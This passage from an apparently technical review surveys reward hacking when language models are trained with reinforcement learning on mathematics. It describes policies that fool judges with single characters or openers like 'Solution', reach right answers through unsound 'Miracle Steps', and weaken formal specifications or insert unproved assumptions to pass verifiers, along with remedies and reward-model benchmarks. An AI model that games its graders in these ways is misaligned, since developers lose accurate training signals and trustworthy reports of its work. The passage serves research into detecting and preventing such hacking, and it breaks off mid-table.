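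With the ordinary process reward model and PQM, the reward rose sharply while the policy filled its answers with repetition and became less accurate. This collapse did not occur with the conditional reward model. Part of the reason is that its rewards are logarithms of probabilities, which are never positive, so repeating a step can't add to the return, just as under Clip. More accurate scoring seems to explain less of the difference. When the same kinds of reward model chose the best of 128 solutions on MATH-500, the conditional one led the ordinary one and PQM by only 1 to 3 points, whereas after reinforcement learning the lead was about 12 points on average.

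Rewards that are never positive could also favour answers with very few steps, as the minimum does. A sentence that claims nothing would earn close to the maximum reward of zero unless the reward model scored it as a failure to answer. Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained their model to give low probabilities to solutions with wrong final answers, which may prevent this. But they trained it on Math-Shepherd's worked solutions, and a policy that stopped attempting the problems would produce very different text.

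## Final-answer checks and model judges

The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided reward-model errors in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) by training on reasoning tasks without a reward model. Its policy R1-Zero trained with GRPO on two equally weighted rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required tags. The developers had found that neural reward models, whether they scored outcomes or steps, were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them to keep up with the policy would also have taken a lot of compute and complicated the pipeline.

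R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, which showed that a long training run could succeed without a learned reward model. DeepSeek still needed reward models to make the finished R1 model helpful and harmless. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on preference scores could lead to reward hacking.

An answer check does not assess the reasoning. It can also reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form, and it cannot grade a proof, which has no final answer to compare.

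### Correct answers that the rules reject

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on solutions to problems from four training sets. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and as many as 22% on one of the harder sets. A rule can easily fail to match equivalent answers, such as 0.5π and 90°, or 180 minutes and 3 hours. The checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger policies, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers.

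A checker's error rate depends heavily on settings that papers rarely report. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. In one audit, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct, reworded answers. One checker in the audit also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more.

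When a checker wrongly rejects a solution, it lowers that solution's advantage, so training pushes the policy away from correct reasoning. Often the policy can adapt by changing how it writes the answer. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker rejected answers in English and the policy switched to Chinese. The policy can't adapt if the checker rejects every form of a correct answer, and the problem then provides no useful training signal.

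Huang and colleagues tried a hybrid checker, in which a language model with 1.5 billion parameters reconsiders only the answers that the rules reject. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with rules alone, its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 55.0%. With the hybrid, accuracy rose to 57.3%, but training took about a quarter longer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based checker matters most when the training answers are hard to verify.

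### Judges that accept empty answers

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model to be a better verifier. Its accuracy improved, but using it in training gave worse results. The middle columns cover answers that the rules had rejected, and give the model's precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) and recall (the share of correct answers it accepted).

| Checker | Precision | Recall | Best accuracy after training | Hacking |
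|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | – | – | 55.0% | None found |
| Rules + original 1.5B model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3% | None found |
| Rules + fine-tuned 1.5B model | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6% | After about 450 iterations |

With the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward jumped while the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long gibberish.

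The original model was also vulnerable. When Huang and colleagues gave it deliberately bad answers to 471 problems, it accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time, compared with 29.5% for the fine-tuned version. They suggest that the policy was too weak to exploit the original model. That is doubtful, since the same policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned one, and the difference between the runs may have been due to chance. The prompts also differed, since the one for trained verifiers included the question. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) advises leaving the question out when possible.

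That paper describes a collapse with a much larger judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which compared each response with the correct answer. The policy came to write only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting them. Gupta and Joshi report that one such opener made up 94% of the outputs, and that symbols and openers like these fooled the judge in 67% of tests on average. Huang and colleagues, using different tricks, fooled the same model only about 1% of the time, so a low rate on one list of attacks is weak evidence of safety.

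Verifiers that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning did much better. Huang and colleagues trained a policy with one of these, xVerify-3B, and the verifier's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. They suggest that written reasoning gives an attacker more to influence, and that training on verdicts alone teaches a model to ignore irrelevant text. The experiment compared different models with different training data, so it can't separate these explanations.

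Developers can also train a judge to reject known tricks. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, this prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judges. A new search still found short strings that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

### Which errors a policy can exploit

The collapses came from errors that the policy could reproduce at will. Random errors do much less harm. Suppose a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho^-$, whatever the solution looks like. With $z=1$ for a right answer and $z=0$ for a wrong one, the expected reward is

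$$\mathbb E[r\mid z] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,z .$$

Subtracting the group average removes the constant $\rho^+$ and leaves the true signal multiplied by $J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. Learning slows as $J$ shrinks, stops when $J$ is zero, and goes in the wrong direction when $J$ is negative. In one experiment, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions reduced $J$ to 0.2, yet Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B was less tolerant and collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards.

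Gupta and Joshi contrast this with a controlled experiment on arithmetic. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar trick worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to use it, presumably because solving the problems brought more reward. By the same reasoning, even an unreliable trick would bring more reward on hard problems, such as one that works 10% of the time on problems that the policy solves 5% of the time.

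### Right answers from unsound reasoning

Even a perfect answer check would reward a lucky guess. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, argue that training on outcomes favours shortcuts whenever a shortcut predicts the reward as well as real reasoning does and is easier to learn. Their theorem depends almost entirely on those two assumptions, so its relevance in practice depends on how often they hold.

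Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, looked for the answer in the solutions themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on final answers alone, and four annotators examined its solutions to problems from four benchmarks. They sorted the flaws in solutions with correct answers into six types:

| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
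| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by $x$ without checking that it isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing $n=1,2,3$ and concluding that a rule always holds | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | Writing the right value after confused work that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
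| Irrelevant error | Finding $x=-5$ instead of 5 when the question asks for $\lvert x\rvert$ | 15 |

These flaws range in seriousness from a missing check for zero, which may take one line to fix, to a Miracle Step, which leaves out the argument entirely.

To investigate how the model reached correct answers through Miracle Steps, Yuan and colleagues made it answer without working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the correct one only 6.4% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the correct one for 83% of problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of those with other flaws, which suggests that it had memorised some answers and jumped to them when its derivation failed. Yuan and colleagues note that the evidence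 is only correlational.

Memorisation also complicates the evidence that answer checking works. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. The cause is still in dispute, but this model can reconstruct over half of the MATH-500 problems when given 60% of their text. Many studies of reward hacking use this model and benchmark, and the gains they report with them may therefore owe little to the reward.

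Larger models from 2025 had the same weakness to a lesser degree. Yuan and colleagues chose 32 problems on which their small model had used flawed reasoning every time it reached the correct answer. GPT-5 used unsound reasoning in 4 of 29 solutions, and o4-mini in 12 of 25. The rates would probably be lower on ordinary problems, because these 32 invite shortcuts.

The proposed remedy is a reward model that grades the whole solution against a rubric written for that problem. Gemini-2.5-Pro writes the rubrics, which include criteria such as an explicit check of every precondition, and uses them to score sample solutions from 0 to 10. A 4-billion-parameter model then learns to predict those scores. It detected unsound solutions better than an existing process reward model did, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.69 against 0.38. However, 17.6% of the solutions it gave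 full marks were unsound, and heavy optimisation would push the policy towards these errors.

Training on the rubric scores instead of final answers reduced Miracle Steps from 175 to 50. Harmless slips rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the policy wrote longer derivations. Yuan and colleagues also counted an AIME problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a correct answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted. The share of problems solved rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, but both figures are probably too high because a single mistaken acceptance is enough. Gemini also produced the rubrics and the training scores, but human checks found that it was a fairly accurate judge and did not favour the rubric-trained policy.

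### When every answer is correct

Yuan and colleagues trained for only 200 steps. In a longer experiment, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards from a rubric judge, GPT-OSS-20B, which read each solution alongside a reference solution and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, reached 44.0% by step 300. The solutions then kept getting longer, and after step 600 accuracy dropped from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the reward approached its maximum.

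They wanted a judge because an answer check can stop providing a training signal. The policy learns nothing from a GRPO group whose solutions are all correct or all wrong, since every solution in it has zero advantage. In their run with answer checking, the share of solutions with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%, and accuracy peaked at 46.3% before falling to 43.0%.

PAPO computes two advantages and adds them. The first is the ordinary GRPO advantage from the answer check. The second compares judge scores $q_i$ only among the set $C$ of correct solutions:

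$$A_i = \frac{z_i-\mathrm{mean}(z)}{\mathrm{std}(z)} + \begin{cases}\dfrac{q_i-\mathrm{mean}_C(q)}{\mathrm{std}_C(q)} & \text{if solution } i \text{ is correct}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A term is zero when all its scores are equal, and the second is also zero when there are fewer than two correct solutions. A wrong solution therefore gains nothing from polish or length. In a group of four, the advantages might be:

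| Solution | Judge score | Answer check only | Answer × judge score | PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, sound | 1 | +1 | +1.51 | +2 |
| Correct, flawed | 0.5 | +1 | +0.30 | 0 |
| Wrong | – | −1 | −0.90 | −1 |
| Wrong | – | −1 | −0.90 | −1 |

PAPO beat training on answers alone in 28 of 30 comparisons across five models and six benchmarks. On OlympiadBench, it reached 51.3%, while multiplying the two rewards reached 46.7%. This gap must come from groups with both correct and incorrect answers, where PAPO separates sound from flawed solutions more strongly. Tan and colleagues attribute the gap partly to multiplication's weak signal when every answer is correct, but in those groups the two methods give identical advantages because dividing by the standard deviation restores the scale.

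PAPO does not fully protect correct answers from the judge's mistakes. Suppose 8 of the 16 solutions in a group are correct, and the judge gives seven of those a 1 and the eighth a 0.5. The eighth gets an advantage of $1-\sqrt7\approx-1.65$, which is lower than the −1 of the wrong solutions. When all the answers are correct, the policy trains only on the judge's scores and could still learn to pad its solutions, as long as its answers stay correct.

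### Penalising steep gradients

The remedies so far change the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, constrain the policy instead. If $J(\phi)$ is the expected proxy reward of a policy with parameters $\phi$, they maximise

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\rVert^2 ,$$

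where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term favours regions where small changes to the policy barely affect its reward. To estimate the effect of the penalty cheaply, they compute the gradient again at slightly shifted parameters and compare the two.

The argument is that hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the proxy reward. For example, a judge might reject a wrong answer but accept the same answer with odd formatting. If similar responses have similar true quality, a large difference in their scores means the proxy is wrong about at least one of them. A policy on a flat part of the reward surface produces fewer such pairs, so the proxy should be more accurate on its outputs.

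In one experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy was trained on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that was given the right answers. Without gradient regularisation, the gradient grew as hacking began, and the true reward collapsed. Adding the gradient penalty prevented the collapse and made the final policy more accurate. With rule-based rewards, the penalty kept the policy from focusing too much on format. R1-Zero's reward can encourage the same problem, because a wrong answer between the right tags earns half the maximum reward. Gradient regularisation also worked better than a KL penalty across the experiments.

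The theory covers only sharp errors and assumes a continuous action space, whereas text is discrete. If a policy always writes "{" and the judge always accepts it, every sample earns the same reward, so the gradient is zero. The penalty can therefore discourage training from reaching that policy, but it does not push training away from it afterwards.

Ackermann and colleagues also found that periodically replacing the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy leads training to flatter regions, where the reward is more accurate. DeepSeek did this every 400 steps when it trained R1-Zero.

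### Grading proofs

For proofs, the reward has to come from reading the argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and score it 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs, and the verifier received a reward of $1-|s'-s|$ for predicting $s'$ when the expert score was $s$.

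A verifier can still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The average quality of the verifier's criticisms, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but training had rewarded the verifier for that model's approval. The verifier's accuracy at predicting proof scores stayed the same.

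The policy that writes the proofs must also grade its own work. When the format is correct, its reward is

$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m ,$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's score, $s'$ the policy's own score and $m$ the meta-verifier's score for the self-assessment. A policy that admits to a worthless proof can earn 0.24, and one that claims the proof is perfect earns nothing. A sound proof with an accurate self-assessment earns the full 1.

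As the policy improves, its mistakes become harder to find. Shao and colleagues kept the verifier up to date by running it many times on each new proof. If enough of the resulting analyses reported faults that the meta-verifier confirmed, the proof got the lowest score those analyses gave. If no analysis found a real fault, the proof got a score of 1. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds.

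Repeated readings catch faults that the verifier sometimes detects, but not faults that it always misses. If it detects a fault 5% of the time, 64 independent readings will all miss that fault only about 4% of the time. The policy also started from the verifier's weights, so both could miss the same faults. The best evidence against widespread hacking is the competition results, which human experts graded. With heavy search, the model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates.

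Later work reuses DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier and the idea behind it. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) first rewards a policy for correct answers, then trains it on the verifier's proof scores. According to the paper, proof scores are more exposed to the judge's quirks than answer checks are. Its training setup guards against solutions that earn reward through their formatting or by disrupting the verifier's input. It also replays rare successful proofs, which would repeat the verifier's mistake if it had wrongly accepted one. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trains a proof verifier with a judge that gives full reward only when the verifier's analysis matches closely, half for a poor match, and nothing for the wrong verdict.

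Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, applied rubric grading to a model with 4 billion parameters. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a seven-point marking scheme for each of about 5,000 problems, and GPT-OSS-20B graded the attempts during training. The model first learned to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. The table shows grades from Gemini 3 Pro on two sets of proof problems:

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench |
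|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 44.9% |
| With about 20 times as much computation per problem | 56.9% | 62.6% |

Reinforcement learning added almost nothing on the first set and 12 points on the second. An experienced evaluator from the team read a sample of the proofs to look for reward hacking. The evaluator agreed with Gemini on most of them, though Gemini's grades were sometimes slightly higher. In one case, Gemini accepted a long computation for an IMO problem, but the evaluator judged the computation incorrect. Qu and colleagues do not regard this as hacking because other models had often tried similar approaches. Their check covered only a small sample and the test grader, so the policy may still have learned to exploit weaknesses specific to GPT-OSS-20B.

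### What formal checking leaves open

With a formal proof, we don't have to trust a judge's reading of the argument. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a small program called the kernel verifies every inference. Formulaic openers and confident prose don't increase the reward, and a Miracle Step fails unless the policy supplies the missing derivation.

Lean can also be used to reward partial work. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean's feedback on each tactic, a command that advances the proof, alongside a reward for the whole proof. The first error counts against the tactics that follow it. Adding up rewards for valid tactics could encourage padding, as adding up step scores did. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) applies similar checks to logic problems in ordinary language. Each step must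 state its conclusion, the earlier steps it uses and the rule of logic it applies.

The kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from the original problem. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a careless translation of a problem about differences can become trivial or false. If a translation introduces contradictory assumptions, any conclusion can be proved from them. In an audit of five formal benchmarks, Gupta and Joshi report 4,833 findings, including empty statements that inflate scores and unprovable ones that lower them.

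Another system translates a policy's most common answer into Lean and gives a reward only if a proof succeeds. Only 84.5% of the answers that passed were correct. Even so, one model trained on this reward reached an average accuracy of 35.40%, against 35.56% when trained on the true answers. Translation errors may do limited harm when the policy can't learn to produce them.

The risk is greater when the policy can change the statement. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes this problem in models trained to write programs with proofs of correctness. A policy can weaken the required result until it is trivially true, exclude the difficult inputs, or insert an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. The paper's reward includes an audit that compares the specification with the original and checks for unproved assumptions, and a failed audit overrides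 the verifier's approval.

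## Measuring how finely a reward model separates solutions

Finding a reward model's weaknesses by training a policy against it takes a lot of compute, so developers would rather first test the reward model on a fixed set of solutions and use its score to predict how well it will withstand optimisation. In mathematics, the most widely used benchmark predicted this very badly, because a reward model could pass it by detecting style. Later benchmarks predict best-of-$n$ accuracy well, but predict the results of reinforcement learning only roughly.

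### What style gives away

Each item in RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark, pairs a chosen response with a rejected one, and the reward model passes if it scores the chosen one higher. In the mathematics items, a person wrote the correct solution, and a version of GPT-4 without preference training wrote the wrong one.

One problem asks for the smallest positive $k$ that makes $240k$ a perfect cube. The human solution factorises 240 and reaches 900 in two lines. GPT-4's solution has eight numbered steps, drops a factor of 2 and reaches the incorrect answer 225. A reward model could get this item right just by scoring shorter solutions higher. The human solutions average 219 tokens, while GPT-4o's step-by-step rewrites of them average 407.

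Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, noticed that the solutions also differ in format, with every correct one putting its final answer in a LaTeX box and every wrong one putting it under the heading "# Answer". Swapping the two formats without changing the mathematics could cut ranking accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

The swap is one of 28 edits in their benchmark, all designed not to change which response is better. Of seven reward models, the most accurate on the original items lost first place after 18 of the edits, so RewardBench may also rank good models in the wrong order. By contrast, the process reward models that Tiwari and colleagues tested handled rewording well but missed many changes to the content.

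### One correct solution against nine wrong ones

*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardMATH, a benchmark built to remove these giveaways. For each problem, GPT-4 rewrites the correct solution, and various models supply nine wrong ones. The reward model passes only if it scores the correct solution above all nine. According to *AceMath* (2024), accuracy on RewardBench had passed 95%, but most reward models scored around 30% or less on RewardMATH.

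Part of that drop occurs because the correct solution must outscore nine wrong ones instead of one. Random guessing would pick the correct solution 50% of the time from a pair but only 10% of the time from ten. A reward model that scored the correct solution above each wrong one 95% of the time, independently of the others, would score it above all nine only 63% of the time.

The same team later changed the test one part at a time, so the effect of style can be separated from the effect of a harder test. The table gives scores from that study, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025). The last column is the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter policy on MATH-500 when the reward model chooses the best of 64 solutions.

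| Reward model | Human vs GPT-4 | Rewrite vs GPT-4 | Rewrite vs one random model | Rewrite vs nine wrong | Best-of-64 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 10 | – |
| Oasst-Pythia-1.4B | 95.1 | 20.2 | 50.6 | 7.0 | 26.2 |
| Beaver-7B | 60.4 | 37.2 | 48.0 | 7.2 | 29.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 97.8 | 98.1 | 68.9 | 20.1 | 39.4 |
| InternLM2-7B | 94.9 | 79.3 | 75.1 | 37.3 | 46.0 |
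| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.4 | 65.2 | 88.9 | 59.4 | 52.8 |

The Oasst model is highly accurate on the original pairs, but its accuracy drops to 20% when GPT-4o rewrites the human solutions, so it was probably rewarding brevity. It does no better than chance against a wrong solution from a randomly chosen model. Rewriting does not affect the Skywork model's accuracy, but that accuracy falls by 29 points when the wrong solutions do not all come from GPT-4, so its scores presumably depended on some other trait of GPT-4's text. The Qwen process reward model is mediocre on the original pairs but easily the best of the five at choosing solutions.

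In the 2024 study, Kim and colleagues pointed out that Oasst, near the top on RewardBench, scored below Beaver, which was at the bottom. Both models' scores in the table are worse than guessing, so their order means little. The more serious problem is that a model that couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones scored 95% on RewardBench.

RewardMATH was the first direct test in mathematics of whether a reward model's ability to separate solutions, measured before optimisation, predicts over-optimisation. Its scores correlated strongly with the accuracy of optimised policies, while RewardBench's barely correlated. Reward models with higher RewardMATH scores also showed less collapse as best-of-$n$ moved further from the starting policy. Most language models acting as judges scored close to zero because they gave right and wrong solutions the same rating.

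### Sixteen designs compared

For the 2025 study, Kim and colleagues collected 14 reward models and tried to find out which kind of benchmark best predicts over-optimisation. They put a number on it using best-of-$n$ with up to 1,024 solutions per problem. Let $t$ be the square root of the KL divergence, $f(t)$ the gain in the gold measure when the gold measure itself picks the solutions, and $g(t)$ the gain when the reward model picks them. The degree of over-optimisation is

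$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(t)-g(t)|\,dt}{\int_0^k f(t)\,dt},$$

where $k$ marks the end of the measured range. Perfect selection gives 0, and selection no better than chance gives about 1.

Despite its name, $\gamma$ measures how much of the possible gain the reward model misses, whether or not accuracy falls. A reward model whose accuracy levels off early can have the same $\gamma$ as one whose accuracy rises and then collapses. Measuring $\gamma$ takes over 500,000 scores per reward model, so researchers have looked for a benchmark that predicts it with less computation.

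The table shows $r^2$, the share of the variation in $\gamma$ that a straight-line fit to the benchmark score explains. The gold measure is correctness, and each of the two columns is for a different policy.

| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Scoring | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 human | 1 from GPT-4 (as in RewardBench) | Correct beats wrong | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1 rewritten | 1 from GPT-4 | Correct beats wrong | 0.18 | 0.12 |
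| 1 rewritten | 1 from Gemma 2 27B | Correct beats wrong | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 rewritten | 1 from a random model | Correct beats wrong | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 1 in three styles | 1 in three styles (as in RM-Bench) | Average over pairs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 1 rewritten | 9 from random models (as in RewardMATH) | Correct beats all | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 3 from random models | 3 from random models | All correct beat all wrong | 0.94 | 0.84 |
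| 3 from random models | 3 from random models | Average over pairs | 0.89 | 0.71 |

Kim and colleagues conclude from these results that correct and wrong solutions should differ as little as possible except in correctness, and that each problem needs several comparisons. They also recommend taking solutions from many models, since rewriting one solution in three styles adds little variety.

The highest correlations are less impressive than they look because both $\gamma$ and the benchmarks use the problems in MATH-500, and $\gamma$ summarises best-of-$n$ accuracy. These correlations mainly show that a small ranking test predicts a large ranking test on the same problems. This helps in choosing a reward model, but falls far short of predicting what a trained policy will exploit.

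PPO is a more independent test, and $\gamma$ still had an $r^2$ above 0.7 in that setting. But the Mistral policies trained with ten different reward models ranged only from 26.0% to 30.2% in accuracy, and each result has a sampling error of about 2 points on 500 problems. InternLM2-7B and the best process reward model were 10 points apart in best-of-64, yet their PPO policies tied at 29.4%. Training ran for two epochs with a KL penalty and a low learning rate, which may have optimised the policies too weakly to expose the worse reward models.

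Kim and colleagues also warn against designing a benchmark to match $\gamma$ as closely as possible. One design had a correlation close to 0.9 with $\gamma$ but an $r^2$ of only 0.74 with PPO accuracy, while another design's $r^2$ was over 0.83. They compare this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They argue that PPO needs a stable learning signal more than a strict ranking, which fits the earlier finding that training can be slow when an accurate reward model has low reward variance. The warning is sensible, but with so few reward models and a narrow range of PPO results, the difference between 0.74 and 0.83 could easily be noise.

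### Errors too rare for a benchmark

Even a perfectly designed set of nine wrong solutions would rarely include the ones that matter when a reward model selects from many samples. The first reward model in the earlier worked example, which overrated one wrong solution in 700, would pass a one-against-nine test with probability $(699/700)^9$, or 98.7%. The cruder model, which recognised only half of the correct solutions, would pass 55% of the time. The first model would therefore score much higher on the benchmark, although it is the better choice only for best-of-10 and the worse one for best-of-1,000.

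Benchmarks can test for rare errors by including them on purpose, though this covers only errors that are already known. *HARVE* (2026) introduces RewardHackBench, which pairs good responses with responses that use known hacking tricks. Eight open reward models ranked the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average, and some did worse than chance against particular tricks. When the trick was to remove expressions of uncertainty, one model ranked the good response higher only 21% of the time. A 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most categories.

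Benchmarks that label solutions by their final answers also don't measure the quality of the reasoning. In *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026), the scores of two process reward models followed the correctness of the answer much more closely than the validity of the steps. Lucky guesses scored about as well as good solutions, and nearly correct solutions scored about as badly as badly wrong ones. Such a model could do well on RewardMATH and still reward unsound reasoning.

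Judges that explain their choices can similarly pick the better of two responses but give a flawed critique. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), this happened on general responses at a rate of 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge.

### Scores in 2026

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that the original RewardBench is now close to saturation, and developers usually report scores on harder benchmarks. *RM-Bench* tests whether reward models detect small errors and whether style affects their scores. At its launch, leading models averaged 46.6% accuracy, below chance, when style favoured the incorrect response. JudgeBench tests factual and logical correctness on difficult questions, including mathematics.

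Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set one correct response against three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. Most of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, which makes it less likely that reward models have trained on them. *Skill-RM* (2026), which introduces a judge that follows written evaluation instructions, reports these overall scores:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
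|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-122B | 82.9 | 84.2 | 85.2 |

A different model scores highest on each benchmark. An 8-billion-parameter model that outputs only a score performs nearly as well as much larger judges, and beats a 70-billion-parameter model of its own kind on all three benchmarks.

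Results in mathematics are weaker than these averages. On the 183 mathematics prompts in RewardBench 2, the Skywork model scored 77.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model acting as a judge, scored 89.8%. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's mathematics score depended heavily on the language model it was built on. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored higher than ones built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

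Malik and colleagues also tested whether benchmark scores predict downstream performance, on a much larger scale than Kim and colleagues did. Across 113 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results on seven tasks, including GSM8K and MATH. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, very low scores predicted poor results, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies.

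Some high-scoring reward models did badly in PPO because they came from a different starting model than the policy or had trained on different prompts. Other benchmarks also did not predict these poor results. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for successful training, and they advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

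### Changing the reward model

Correlations across reward models also cannot show that separating solutions better makes a reward model harder to exploit. Reward models that separate solutions better usually differ in other ways too, such as size, training data or knowledge of mathematics, and any of these differences could be the cause. For example, *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) compared eight open language models and found a correlation of 0.83 between their accuracy on MATH problems and their scores on RewardMATH. To show that discrimination itself helps, an experiment has to change the reward model while keeping the policy and the optimisation the same.

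Wu and colleagues did this by training a reward model to ignore wording. For a response $y$ with a target score $s$, they generated a paraphrase $\tilde y$ and minimised

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2 .$$

The second term penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. With $\alpha=10$, the reward model also became more robust to edits it had never trained on. Although the training data were open-ended conversations, the improvement extended to RewardBench's coding and mathematics items. The edits lowered accuracy on these items by 15.8 points, compared with 20.7 points for a reward model trained in the ordinary way.

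The more robust model was slightly less accurate on the unedited items in every category, including a drop from 86.6% to 84.9% in coding and mathematics. Even so, a Llama judge preferred its best-of-64 choices on general prompts to the ordinary model's in up to 59% of comparisons. This is some evidence against the guess by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that reward models with equal held-out loss are equally robust, but it isn't conclusive, because accuracy on RewardBench is not the same as held-out loss. The comparison also used a single value of $n$, so it doesn't show whether the more robust model would peak at a larger $n$.

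### Rubrics from good and great responses

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues tested the practical implications of their theorem that errors among the best responses matter most. Their experiments covered general chat, health and finance, but not mathematics. Each prompt had a rubric of weighted yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4.1-mini checked each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the response met.

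GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric from the prompt alone. It then read a pair of responses, identified what distinguished them, and added or sharpened criteria accordingly. The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The longer versions repeated this step four times, each time on the two responses that scored highest under the current rubric. The most diverse version used 16 responses from several strong models.

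Two great responses to one medical question tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the response must call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

The policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, was then trained with GRPO on each kind of rubric. The win rates are against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model, as judged by GPT-4.1. The last two columns show how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of strong and weak responses, counting ties as errors.

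| Rubric | General chat | Health | Finance | Agreement, strong pairs | Agreement, weak pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
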